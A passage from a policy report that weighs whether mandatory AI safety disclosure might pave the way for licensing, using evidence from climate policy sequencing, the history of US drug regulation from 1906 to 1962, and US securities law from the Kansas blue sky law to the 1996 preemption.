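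The finding fits the prediction that companies restrain themselves more when they face a bigger threat. But customers, employees or neighbours in those states may also have pressured factories, even without any prospect of a new law. The test also doesn't show that the cuts prevented legislation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds, in a later model, that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

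### How mild policies can lead to strict ones

Research on policy sequencing starts from cases in which governments moved from mild climate policies to stricter ones. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner describe how California and the European Union supported clean technologies before they put a direct price on carbon. The support made the technologies cheaper and created industries with a financial interest in further emissions cuts. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Clean energy companies grow, lobby for stronger policies, and grow further because of them.

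Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, set out a more general theory. They name four barriers that can keep a government from adopting a strict policy:

- The policy costs too much.
- The groups that would lose from it have more political power than those that would gain.
- Officials lack the expertise, legal authority or public trust to carry it out.
- Other countries or states don't follow, so business and emissions move there.

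A mild policy leads to a stricter one if it weakens the barrier that limits what the government can do. Removing some other barrier won't help much. For example, a government with excellent officials still can't pass a law that a powerful industry can block.

Of the barriers to stricter rules, disclosure seems best suited to reducing officials' lack of expertise. In Germany, early laws helped officials gain that expertise. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, mainly to handle nuclear safety, and the ministry knew little about energy policy. It became responsible for a law supporting renewable electricity in 1991, and used the experience to design the much more ambitious law of 2000. When the European Union introduced emissions trading, Germany set up an authority with about 160 staff to run it.

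California's Air Resources Board had likewise spent decades regulating air quality before it took on climate policy. In both places, officials learned by running programmes in which they had to make decisions and enforce rules. An office that only receives reports from AI developers would get less practice at both.

Starting with a milder policy can also change the balance of political power. In 2010, Californian businesses that had benefited from earlier environmental policies helped to defeat a ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed the state's climate rules. A disclosure law seems less likely to create such supporters for AI licensing, because it pays no subsidies. It might create work for auditors, testing companies and safety specialists, who would gain from stricter rules, but these groups would probably be much smaller than the renewable energy industry.

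Montfort (2023) found some evidence for sequencing among voters. The experiment asked Swiss voters to choose between policy packages shortly before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law, which voters narrowly rejected. People who thought earlier policies had brought effective benefits were more supportive of higher carbon prices. Areas with more charging stations for electric cars also showed more support for carbon prices on transport. These are associations, and people who like climate policy may judge all of it more favorably. The results may also apply less to disclosure rules, which give most people nothing as visible as a charging station.

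Mild policies can also create new obstacles to stricter ones, which Pahle and colleagues call "bad lock-in". They cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies, which grew with the help of subsidies, came to oppose replacing those subsidies with a stricter carbon price. Exempting older factories from new rules is another common concession that governments find hard to withdraw. Such concessions aren't always permanent, though. Power companies at first received free permits under European emissions trading, but later had to buy them at auction.

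A government has to learn that a policy path is bad before it can leave it, and Pahle and colleagues consider monitoring essential for learning this. Disclosure is a form of monitoring, so it has an advantage over a subsidy as a first step, provided officials use the reports.

Pahle and colleagues also say that to show one policy led to another, a researcher has to identify the barrier to a stricter policy, show how the earlier policy weakened it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously, and they present their own cases as a source of hypotheses. For example, California passed a law on vehicle emissions in 2002 and a much broader climate law in 2006, but that order doesn't prove that the first law made the second possible.

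### How far the findings apply to AI disclosure

The experiments measured opinions within minutes of people learning about a mild policy, but a disclosure law would operate for years before a legislature voted on licensing. In that time, a developer's report might reveal that its model can help someone make a weapon, which could increase support for licensing. Advocates of disclosure are counting on this effect, but the experiments left it out, since a nudge reveals nothing new about climate change. The experiments also left out years of company lobbying, which could further weaken support for licensing.

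A fall in public support also doesn't necessarily lower the chance of enactment. In the order experiment with online participants, support for the carbon tax fell from 61% to 43%, so the tax lost its majority. Support fell by nearly as much among the policy school graduates, from 76% to 59%, but most of them still backed the tax. A few legislators and company lobbyists may matter more to an AI bill than general opinion does, but the results for government officials and policy graduates suggest that people close to power react to mild measures in much the same way as everyone else.

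The experiments give a reason to be less confident that licensing will follow disclosure, particularly if politicians present disclosure as a solution. But they don't provide a number that could be used in a calculation about AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested this question on AI directly, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could ask three groups whether they support licensing, after telling the second group that developers must already publish their safety tests and showing the third an alarming result published under such a law. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much knowing about the law reduces support for licensing, and comparing the second and third would show whether an alarming disclosure restores it.

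## American drug law from labels to approval, 1902–1962

American drug law is the usual precedent for moving from disclosure to approval. In 1906 Congress required honest labels on medicines. In 1938 it gave officials a chance to stop a new drug before it went on sale, and in 1962 it barred new drugs from the market until officials had approved them. Supporters of starting with transparency rules would expect that order. But the first and last laws were 56 years apart, and each of the later two came shortly after a drug disaster.

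### Honest labels

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Journalists and novelists supplied the final push. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants, and Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed the dangers of patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public. The Pure Food and Drugs Act that followed had three main rules for medicines:

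- A drug listed in the official pharmacopoeias had to meet their standards of strength, quality and purity, or state on its label how it differed.
- The label had to give the amount of any of eleven dangerous substances in the drug, including alcohol, cocaine and heroin.
- The label could not carry a false or misleading statement about the drug or its ingredients.

Under the *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906*, a maker did not have to name any other ingredient, test the product or send the government anything. The maximum fine for a first offence of shipping a mislabelled drug across state lines was $200.

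The Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, enforced the law by analysing samples. If a sample broke the rules, the owner got a hearing and the department then passed the case to a prosecutor. Companies filed no reports, so officials learned about products from their own laboratory work. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the bureau, expected enforcement to be friendly. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) describes his belief that companies would comply once chemists had explained their violations.

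Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer was a quack cure, a set of tablets and tonics labeled as able to destroy impurities in the blood and help cure cancer. Prosecutors charged that the products were worthless and that Johnson knew it. The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", which a buyer could easily have taken for a government endorsement.

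In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Johnson. Justice Holmes, writing for the majority, accepted that the labels were false or at least misleading, but held that the Act covered only false statements about what a product was. The Act's examples of misbranding concerned identity, such as a wrong country of origin or a substituted ingredient. Holmes also read the bureau's powers narrowly because it lacked medical expertise. He pointed out that Congress had left the examination of drugs to chemists, a natural choice for questions about ingredients but an odd one for questions about medical effects.

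Three justices dissented. Justice Hughes noted that Congress had considered limiting the clause to ingredients and had then broadened it. He also listed some of the nearly thirty cases in which sellers accused of false cure claims had pleaded guilty or let officials seize the goods. One seller had marketed Gowan's Pneumonia Cure as an easily absorbed food for the lungs. After the ruling, the Act no longer prohibited such a claim.

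A year later, U.S. Congress (1912) passed the Sherley Amendment, which banned claims about curative effects that were "false and fraudulent". The word "fraudulent" made the ban hard to enforce. Prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy had a defence. The bureau lost several cases against egregious products, although its seizures of mislabelled and adulterated drugs increased in the 1920s and 1930s.

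### What the bureau learned

In *How do Regulators Regulate?* (2006), the economist Marc Law argues that the bureau had little ability to deter violations of the Act and succeeded only where it could offer companies something in return, such as a certificate of quality or help improving a product. From 1934, for instance, packers of Gulf coast shrimp could stamp their cans to show that the government had supervised production. The bureau had nothing comparable to offer a company whose business depended on a worthless medicine.

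The bureau became skilled at gathering evidence that would persuade a court. One of its scientists, Burton Howard, developed a way to measure the mould in ketchup, which proved indispensable in food cases. Officials also learned where the law was weakest. David Cavers, a lawyer and insider in the effort to replace the 1906 Act, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the proposals came mainly from the FDA, whose enforcement experience had exposed too many defects for a few amendments to repair.

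The agency learned from regulating contaminated fruit that it needed legally binding limits. Growers sprayed apples with insecticide containing lead and arsenic, and for many years officials spent a substantial part of a small budget keeping heavily contaminated fruit off the market. The government had set limits for the residue, but they did not bind the courts, so in each contested case officials had to convince a jury that a seemingly tiny amount of poison was dangerous. In 1933 officials asked for the power to set limits with the force of law.

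This experience supports the claim that a government can learn to write better rules by enforcing weak ones. But almost everything on the list concerns litigation and gaps in the statute. The 1906 Act produced very little evidence about whether particular drugs were safe, because it never required anyone to test them.

### The stalled bill

In 1933, Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, started the effort to replace the Act. The FDA wanted to prohibit false therapeutic claims outright, extend regulation to cosmetics and medical devices, confirm its right to inspect factories, and take control of advertising. It did not ask that new drugs require approval.

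The drafters had considered licensing, at least in principle. Cavers, one of the drafters, thought it would greatly increase consumer protection if it were feasible. But their instructions were to keep the existing framework, in which officials policed products after sale. After the new law passed, Cavers still believed that a more ambitious bill would have failed. He also doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of licensing the whole field, despite more than thirty years of regulating labels.

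The bill met powerful opposition even without it. Makers of patent medicines objected to the new controls, and publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the experts on spray residue. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its authority over advertising. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

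According to Cavers, most opponents expected some bill to pass, so they tried to narrow it rather than block it. They wanted a law that would spare them embarrassing changes while leaving the public believing it was acceptable. Critics of disclosure-first policies fear that AI companies will use the same strategy. But the critics can also take a warning from the 1930s. Consumers' Research, a militant consumer group, attacked each compromise, and liberals who heard that the bill was "emasculated" largely stopped helping. Cavers thought their absence made it easier for opponents to weaken the bill further.

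Federal law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence Congress, so officials instead assembled an exhibition of dangerous products that were legal to sell. FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* describes the exhibition, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. It included Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman; Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users; and Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes. A diabetic who took Banbar in place of insulin would die, but its producer had been tried under the Sherley Amendment and acquitted.

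The exhibition attracted public attention but did not get the bill passed. In April 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the agency authority over even the advertising that affected health, and the bill failed in that Congress.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, taken as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the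 company then sent out 633 shipments.

Diethylene glycol is a deadly poison. Medical journals had already reported that it could damage the kidneys, and a simple animal test would have shown the danger, but the law required neither a test nor a literature search. The label didn't mention the solvent, which was not one of the eleven substances Congress had listed in 1906. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

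Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard three days later from a physician in New York. Its inspectors found that Massengill already knew and had sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, stronger message.

Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the drug. They examined thousands of sales slips, tracked down 200 salesmen and recovered one bottle from a patient's grave. They and local officials retrieved just over 234 of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, and patients had drunk the rest. The agency had built a field force capable of this search over three decades of enforcing the label law.

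The legal basis for the search was the drug's misleading name, because the FDA had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. An "elixir" should contain alcohol, and this one did not. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained publicly that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the official notice of the case, records a guilty plea and a fine of $16,800. The library also holds the notice of a second plea, with a fine of $9,300, which brought the total to about $250 for each death.

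According to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, warnings in medical journals had already led the FDA to survey manufacturers of the new drug, sulfanilamide, that summer and outline a plan for regulation, but the agency could not put the plan into effect in time. Better information might have sped this up, though officials still lacked the power to make a company prove its product safe before selling it.

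None of the pending bills would have given them that power. Cavers admits that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one, although officials would have had a sounder reason to seize the drug. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, recommended licensing new drugs, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, quickly introduced a separate measure to control them. Under this measure, a company could sell a drug only if experts generally recognised it as safe or the Secretary had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938.

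The clearest effect of the elixir disaster was to add controls on new drugs to a bill that had lacked them. Historians often credit the disaster with the whole 1938 Act, but Cavers claims less for it, and he is probably right. He thought throughout the campaign that some new law would pass. Even after the deaths, the House gave the apple growers much of what they wanted on judicial review, and the Federal Trade Commission kept control of advertising.

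### From a waiting period to approval

The controls that became law in June 1938 were milder than Copeland's first version. A company had to submit an application with its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and its proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials objected. Officials could extend this period to as long as 180 days, and after a hearing they could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or showed that the drug was unsafe. The system was really notification with a power to object, though both the FDA's history and Law, in an overview of the period, call it pre-market approval. A company could start selling even if no official had read its application.

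In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had recently joined the agency, found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. Each new submission from Merrell restarted the sixty-day review period, and each time Kelsey found the application incomplete before the period ended. She was particularly concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

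Thousands of babies in Europe were born with deformities. The United States had few cases, and those occurred because Merrell had distributed tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use, which the 1938 Act barely restricted. Kelsey's resistance shows how effective a waiting period can be when a capable official uses it. But the system relied heavily on her, since the application could have taken effect if a less stubborn reviewer had done nothing.

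Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. His reform bill had lost many of its stronger provisions by the time the thalidomide story broke in the American press in July 1962. Congress restored some of them and passed the Drug Amendments that October.

The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. Companies also had to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug was effective for its intended use. The FDA gained access to company records, greater authority over clinical trials, and the power to set manufacturing standards and regulate prescription drug advertising.

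A requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Reformers had wanted that requirement for other reasons, and the thalidomide disaster brought them the votes to pass it in 1962. The 1937 disaster, by contrast, had added a new requirement to a bill that was already pending.

Economists still disagree about how much harm the 1962 amendments did. According to Law, Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the amendments sharply reduced the flow of new drugs and imposed large losses on society. Temin replied in 1980 that much of the decline had come before 1962, but Law finds that later studies support the view that requiring approval reduces the supply of new medicines.

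### Drugs already on the market

The 1938 Act grandfathered medicines already on sale, so long as their labels made the same claims as before. The stricter 1962 amendments also required companies, after a two-year grace period, to show the effectiveness of drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

The FDA didn't have enough medical staff to review them all. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of experts to evaluate more than 3,000 products and some 16,000 claims that companies made for them. The panels finished within about three years. The FDA took far longer to act on their findings, because it had to give manufacturers a chance to defend each product, and some of them sued. The Supreme Court upheld the main features of the process in 1973. By then public health groups had also obtained a court order requiring the agency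 to speed up.

By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products:

| Outcome by 1984 | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |

Nearly a third of the products had therefore failed, after years of lawful sale with labels that described what they were supposed to do. The FDA still had cases to decide 22 years after Congress required proof of effectiveness. Nonprescription medicines went through a separate review that began in 1972 and continued for decades. Some medicines from before 1938 stayed on the market even longer. In 2006 the FDA began a new campaign against unapproved drugs. It thought there might be several thousand, and some were descendants of products that had claimed the original exemption.

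### Accumulated capacity or disaster

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has spent much of his career studying why the FDA acquired these powers. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which he wrote with Gisela Sin, begins with the standard answer that a shocking event energises the public and politicians respond with a law. Officials play a much larger part in *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the agency. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of the book, he documents officials' efforts to exploit opportunities and expand their influence.

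Effectiveness is one of his best examples. The 1938 Act mentioned only safety, but during the 1950s FDA medical officers increasingly asked whether drugs worked. They reasoned that a useless drug for a serious disease was unsafe because patients might take it instead of a treatment that could help them. On this account, in 1962 Congress was partly writing into law what reviewers had already begun to do.

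Carpenter and Ezell give some of the credit to people outside the FDA. Drug review depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and the design of clinical trials, many of which would have happened under any drug law. In their account, scientific progress and particular crises together produced the laws of 1938 and 1962.

Disasters explain the timing of these laws better than anything else. The 1933 reform bill went more than four years without controls on new drugs, then gained them within months of the elixir deaths. But a disaster doesn't determine how a government responds. West Germany had far more thalidomide victims than the United States, yet it did not pass a law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness before approval until 1976. The United States could act in 1962 partly because it already had officials whose job was to review drug applications.

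Those officials had learned the job under the 1938 Act. For 24 years they had received test results from companies and had to decide within a fixed period whether the results were good enough. The Bureau of Chemistry had received no such results between 1906 and 1938. The American case is therefore good evidence that notification with a power to object can prepare a government for licensing. It is weaker evidence that disclosure can do so, although a law that required companies to publish their safety tests would have taught officials more than the labels of 1906 did.

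### Vaccines and supplements

Congress required licences for vaccine makers without first trying disclosure rules. In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them a diphtheria antitoxin that the city had made from the blood of an infected horse. Nine more died of tetanus in Camden, New Jersey, after smallpox vaccinations. In July 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines, antitoxins and similar products to have a federal licence to sell them across state lines. The Act also allowed government inspectors to enter their premises.

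The government didn't have a complete set of tests when it began licensing. Its Hygienic Laboratory, a small research institution that helped to run the system, didn't set an official standard for the strength of diphtheria antitoxin until 1905. Officials learned while they already had the power to refuse a licence. People who favour starting with disclosure rules tend to assume that this power must come later.

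Vaccines and serums were unusually easy to regulate. They had few manufacturers, and the larger ones welcomed a law that would restore public confidence and burden careless competitors. Scientists understood how tetanus contaminated a serum and could check a batch by injecting it into animals. Ordinary medicines came from a much larger and more varied industry, with powerful friends in the press and in Congress. From 1902 to 1938, the United States licensed vaccine makers but required little more than honest labels from other drug makers, so successful licensing of vaccines did not automatically spread to other medicines.

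Dietary supplements show that a capable agency may not be enough either. By 1994 the FDA had decades of experience evaluating drugs and wanted tighter control of the health claims on vitamins and herbal products. Manufacturers and their customers campaigned against this, and Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. Companies can sell supplements without approval. If a label claims that a product supports some function of the body, the label must also say that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, and the company must notify the agency within 30 days after it starts selling the product.

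A company must generally notify the FDA 75 days before selling a supplement with an ingredient that was not on the American market before 15 October 1994. The FDA can object, but to remove a supplement as unsafe, it has to prove the danger itself. This arrangement is a stable endpoint, since by 2026 it had lasted 32 years, as long as the 1906 Act lasted before Congress replaced it.

Ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold as a weight-loss supplement, was linked to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA first proposed restrictions in 1997 but did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after receiving reports of more than 100 deaths. Metabolife, a leading seller, had collected more than 13,000 health complaints about its product before it handed them over in 2002. Congress responded in 2006 with another disclosure duty, requiring supplement companies to report serious injuries and deaths to the FDA.

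## American securities law: disclosure in place of merit review

Securities law in the United States developed in the opposite order from drug law. From 1911, officials in Kansas could forbid the sale of a stock or bond because they thought it a bad investment, and other states soon passed similar laws. In 1933 Congress passed a national law that only required sellers to tell the truth. In 1996 Congress took away the states' power to reject many offerings. Federal law has continued to rely on disclosure for ordinary stocks and bonds for more than 90 years, but investment funds came under much stricter rules in 1940.

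### Kansas and the first blue sky law

*Blue Sky Laws* (DRE, 2023) explains that Kansans in the early 1900s were unhappy with the interest banks paid while prices were rising, and bought highly dubious securities instead. Joseph Dolley, the state's banking commissioner, had been a grocer and then a banker in a town of 277 people, where neighbours came to him for financial advice. According to Ress (2023), one neighbour told him about a land scheme in New Mexico.

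In a 1910 report quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2011), Dolley asked legislators to make sellers of securities register with the state, supply any information it demanded and submit to "a full examination of their affairs" if officials wanted one. The law that took effect on 10 March 1911 also let officials reject a company whose plans were "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive", or whose investment did not "promise a fair return". Under this approach, called merit review, officials judge whether an investment is good enough to sell, as well as whether the seller describes it honestly.

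Within two years more than half of the state legislatures were considering similar bills, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had a securities law. People called them blue sky laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. Not all of these laws involved merit review. New York's Martin Act of 1921 gave prosecutors strong powers against fraud but did not require anyone to get an investment approved.

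Dolley claimed that the Kansas law blocked hundreds of dubious ventures, but Ress (2023) points out in *The Kansas Blue Sky Act of 1911* that the fees Dolley's office collected suggest a more modest operation. The office did shut down a Ponzi scheme and two dubious irrigation offerings, but it could not stop Kansans from falling for a fake railroad promotion.

State borders were probably a bigger weakness than small offices, because a promoter whom one state had rejected could sell by post from another.

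### The two bills of 1933

Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote the first draft of a federal securities law in 1933. Under his draft, companies would have registered their securities with the commission, which could have revoked a registration if it decided that the business was unsound and revocation would serve the public. The commission could also have acted against dishonesty. According to NAB Reports, a trade bulletin for broadcasters, it could have revoked or suspended a registration as soon as an advertisement didn't match the information on file.

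Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor and adviser to President Roosevelt, recruited James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran to write a replacement for Thompson's bill. They drafted it in a Washington hotel in April 1933, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. They thought it unwise to let the government judge whether companies were sound, according to the encyclopedia entry *Securities Regulation*. The Senate passed Thompson's bill, but the House passed the three lawyers' version, which prevailed in negotiations between the two chambers and became the Securities Act of 1933.

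Suppose a company wants to raise $1 million for a gold mine and will pay $400,000 of it to the promoters. Under Thompson's draft, officials could have called the business unsound and stopped the sale. Under the Act, the company must file a statement describing the mine, its finances and the payment, wait 20 days, and give buyers a prospectus with the main facts. Officials can stop the sale if the statement is false or incomplete, but not because the investment is poor.

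The waiting period makes the Act resemble a notification system in which officials can object, but they can object only to the description of a security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which took over enforcement in 1934, explained in a 1939 speech to state regulators that it had no power to judge a security's merits.

Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice by 1933, had set out the reasoning in *Other People's Money* (1914). He wanted investors to know what bankers charged for selling them securities, but thought the law "should not seek to prevent investors from making bad bargains". His model was the labelling rule in the 1906 food and drug law. He also insisted that the information go directly to investors, because a statement filed with an official would be almost as useless as a list of ingredients kept in a government office.

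Others doubted that officials could judge the merits of securities. Roosevelt warned against any federal action that people might take as a guarantee of a security's value, a reasonable worry after sellers of quack medicines had advertised them as "guaranteed" under the 1906 Act. Douglas and Bates (1933), in *The Federal Securities Act of 1933*, argued that the state should not pronounce investments sound or unsound, if only because new technology, competition and recessions would ruin many honest businesses.

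### Douglas on disclosure as a first step

William O. Douglas, the Yale law professor who co-wrote that article, later chaired the SEC and joined the Supreme Court. Douglas (1933) praised the liability rules in the bill before it passed. But *Protecting the Investor* (Douglas, 1934) called disclosure secondary to the controls that finance needed. He wrote that the people who most needed guidance either could not understand a balance sheet or were too eager for a quick profit to care what it showed. The statement would also be out of date within months, because the 1933 Act required it only when a company issued the security. Congress addressed this a few months later by requiring regular reports from companies listed on stock exchanges.

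Douglas also thought the Act would burden the wrong companies. A large business with many subsidiaries would struggle to describe itself accurately, while a simple oil-well or gold-mine scheme, the sort behind many of the scandals, could register easily.

He then considered the defence that the Act was "but a first step" toward greater control of finance. He rejected it because he thought the Act assumed an economy of small, simple firms that investors could understand. He argued that enforcing or amending the Act without an immediate plan for broader control would "merely delay or postpone genuine or permanent control".

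Douglas proposed instead that industry bodies approve or reject new securities under government supervision. Companies that won approval would face lighter liability, much as Ball's scheme for private governance would shield certified AI developers from some lawsuits. The rest would face a harsher disclosure law or might lose the right to sell across state lines. Douglas thought the states had gained useful experience with such control, and that their weak enforcement should not discredit the idea. But he admitted a federal agency with this power would have to be larger and more complex than any that had existed.

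In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes on which Douglas had based his plan. He wrongly predicted that strict enforcement would destroy the Securities Act, as it had destroyed Prohibition. His worry about delay proved more accurate, since Congress never gave the SEC a general power to reject unsound securities.

### Why the disclosure regime lasted

The Act made people and companies financially liable for false statements. Landis (1933), in *The Securities Act of 1933*, a speech to New York accountants, listed who could be liable: the company, its directors and chief officers, the underwriters who brought the securities to market, and experts such as the accountants themselves. A director or accountant could avoid liability by showing reasonable care.

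Damages could greatly exceed the harm from the false statement. In one of Landis's examples, a careless error makes a bond worth $90 sell for $100, and the price later falls to $30 for unrelated reasons. A buyer who sold at $30 could recover the full $70 loss. Landis defended this as a deterrent, because neither ordinary lawsuits nor criminal law had stopped some sellers from hiding important facts. In 1934 Congress let defendants subtract any loss they could prove had another cause, which would leave $10 in this example.

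Ordinary investors could benefit from the filings without reading them. Douglas and Bates expected expert investors and advisory services to study the facts and trade on them, bringing the security's price closer to its value. Forty years later Sommer (1973), then an SEC commissioner, conceded in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* that most individuals rarely looked at filings, and relied largely on professional analysts for evidence about what companies should disclose.

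Sommer also argued that disclosure changed behaviour before anything became public. Lawyers often saw a company abandon a questionable deal with an insider because it would have had to report the deal. When the Penn Central railroad was close to collapse, a lawyer for the underwriters insisted on full disclosure in a planned bond offering, and the offering was cancelled. Sommer, as an SEC commissioner, had reason to pick flattering examples, but the Penn Central case shows how liability can make private professionals do some of a regulator's work.

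Auditors and securities lawyers also gained from the system. Companies had to file audited accounts, which gave auditors a steady market. Sommer quoted a critic, Henry Manne, who joked that the complexity of securities law was highly correlated with the income of securities lawyers. Both professions could get more business from more disclosure, without a return to merit review, whereas the clean energy companies in the climate case lobbied for stricter policy.

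The SEC also used its growing expertise to extend disclosure. In 1969 it proposed that companies report results separately for each line of business. Companies replied that many already did so voluntarily, but the commission required it anyway. Sommer cited a later survey of 70 companies that had given this breakdown in their official filings. Only 45 of them gave one in their annual reports to shareholders.

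### Whether disclosure helped investors

The economist George Stigler was among the first to test the system. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared large new industrial stocks from 1923–28, before federal regulation, with those from 1949–55. He measured each stock's price against the market average for five years after its issue. A score of 100 meant that the stock had kept pace with the market.

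| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers fell almost a fifth behind the market within a year. The later stocks did significantly better after three and four years, but Stigler attributed much of this to the many companies that issued stock in 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that registration had no important effect on the quality of new securities, and doubted that the SEC had saved buyers "one dollar" after the costs of regulation.

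Stigler's published figures contained errors. The legal scholar Joel Seligman reports that Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later stocks did better in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation favoured the later stocks in four years out of five, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Seligman also criticises the test for ignoring dividends and differences in how strongly each stock responded to the market, though Stigler had thought that including dividends might favour the 1920s. A comparison of periods two decades apart also can't separate the effect of the law from everything else that changed.

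The prices of the later stocks also varied much less, with a standard deviation after one year of 23.9, compared with 43.7 in the 1920s. Friend and Herman thought buyers had better information and so got fewer surprises. Stigler suspected regulation had kept new companies out. Companies less than three years old had made 38 of 53 common stock issues in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. If he was right, a disclosure law had excluded some risky ventures without giving officials any power to reject them.

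George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales figures before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made this compulsory with the 38% that had not. If investors needed the figures, the law should have affected the second group more. Benston found no measurable benefit. He also looked for price movements when companies filed their annual reports. Sommer replied that investors usually knew the earnings weeks before the filing, and that the prospect of liability for a false filing kept companies honest in their earlier announcements.

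Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, applied a narrower test to Benston's two groups. They measured how strongly share prices responded in the three days around each earnings announcement. After the 1934 Act, the response grew more among companies that had previously withheld their sales figures, which suggests that investors found their reports more informative. It also grew more where the SEC enforced the law more intensively. Companies took several years to comply fully with the sales requirement, yet the response rose immediately, so enforcement and accounting standards may have mattered more than the figures. The study does not estimate the Act's costs.

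The clearest evidence of a gain to shareholders comes from a 1964 law that extended the disclosure requirements to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the most affected companies with similar exchange-listed companies that already had to disclose. From when the law was proposed to when it took effect, the affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more. The researchers suggested that disclosure made managers pay closer attention to shareholders' interests, but they could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

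These results are good evidence that mandatory disclosure achieved something. They don't show whether it worked better than merit review would have, because none of the studies compared the two.

### The 1996 preemption

The 1933 Act set minimum federal requirements and left the states' powers in place. A company selling shares nationally had to satisfy the SEC and, unless it qualified for an exemption, the merit reviewers in each state that had them. Many states exempted stocks listed on the largest exchanges, but reviewers could still block offerings by well-known companies. In December 1980, Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because it considered the offering too risky.

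The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 created a class of "covered securities" that states may not reject on their merits. The class includes stocks listed on the main national exchanges, shares in mutual funds and many private offerings. States can still prosecute fraud, collect fees and require copies of federal filings. They can also review offerings outside it, such as many small unlisted ones.

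Supporters argued that a company selling to the whole country should not have to get permission from dozens of states as well as register with the SEC. Congress did not create a federal review to replace the state reviews of listed stocks. Instead, the exchanges did some of the screening through their own listing standards, such as minimum earnings or market value.

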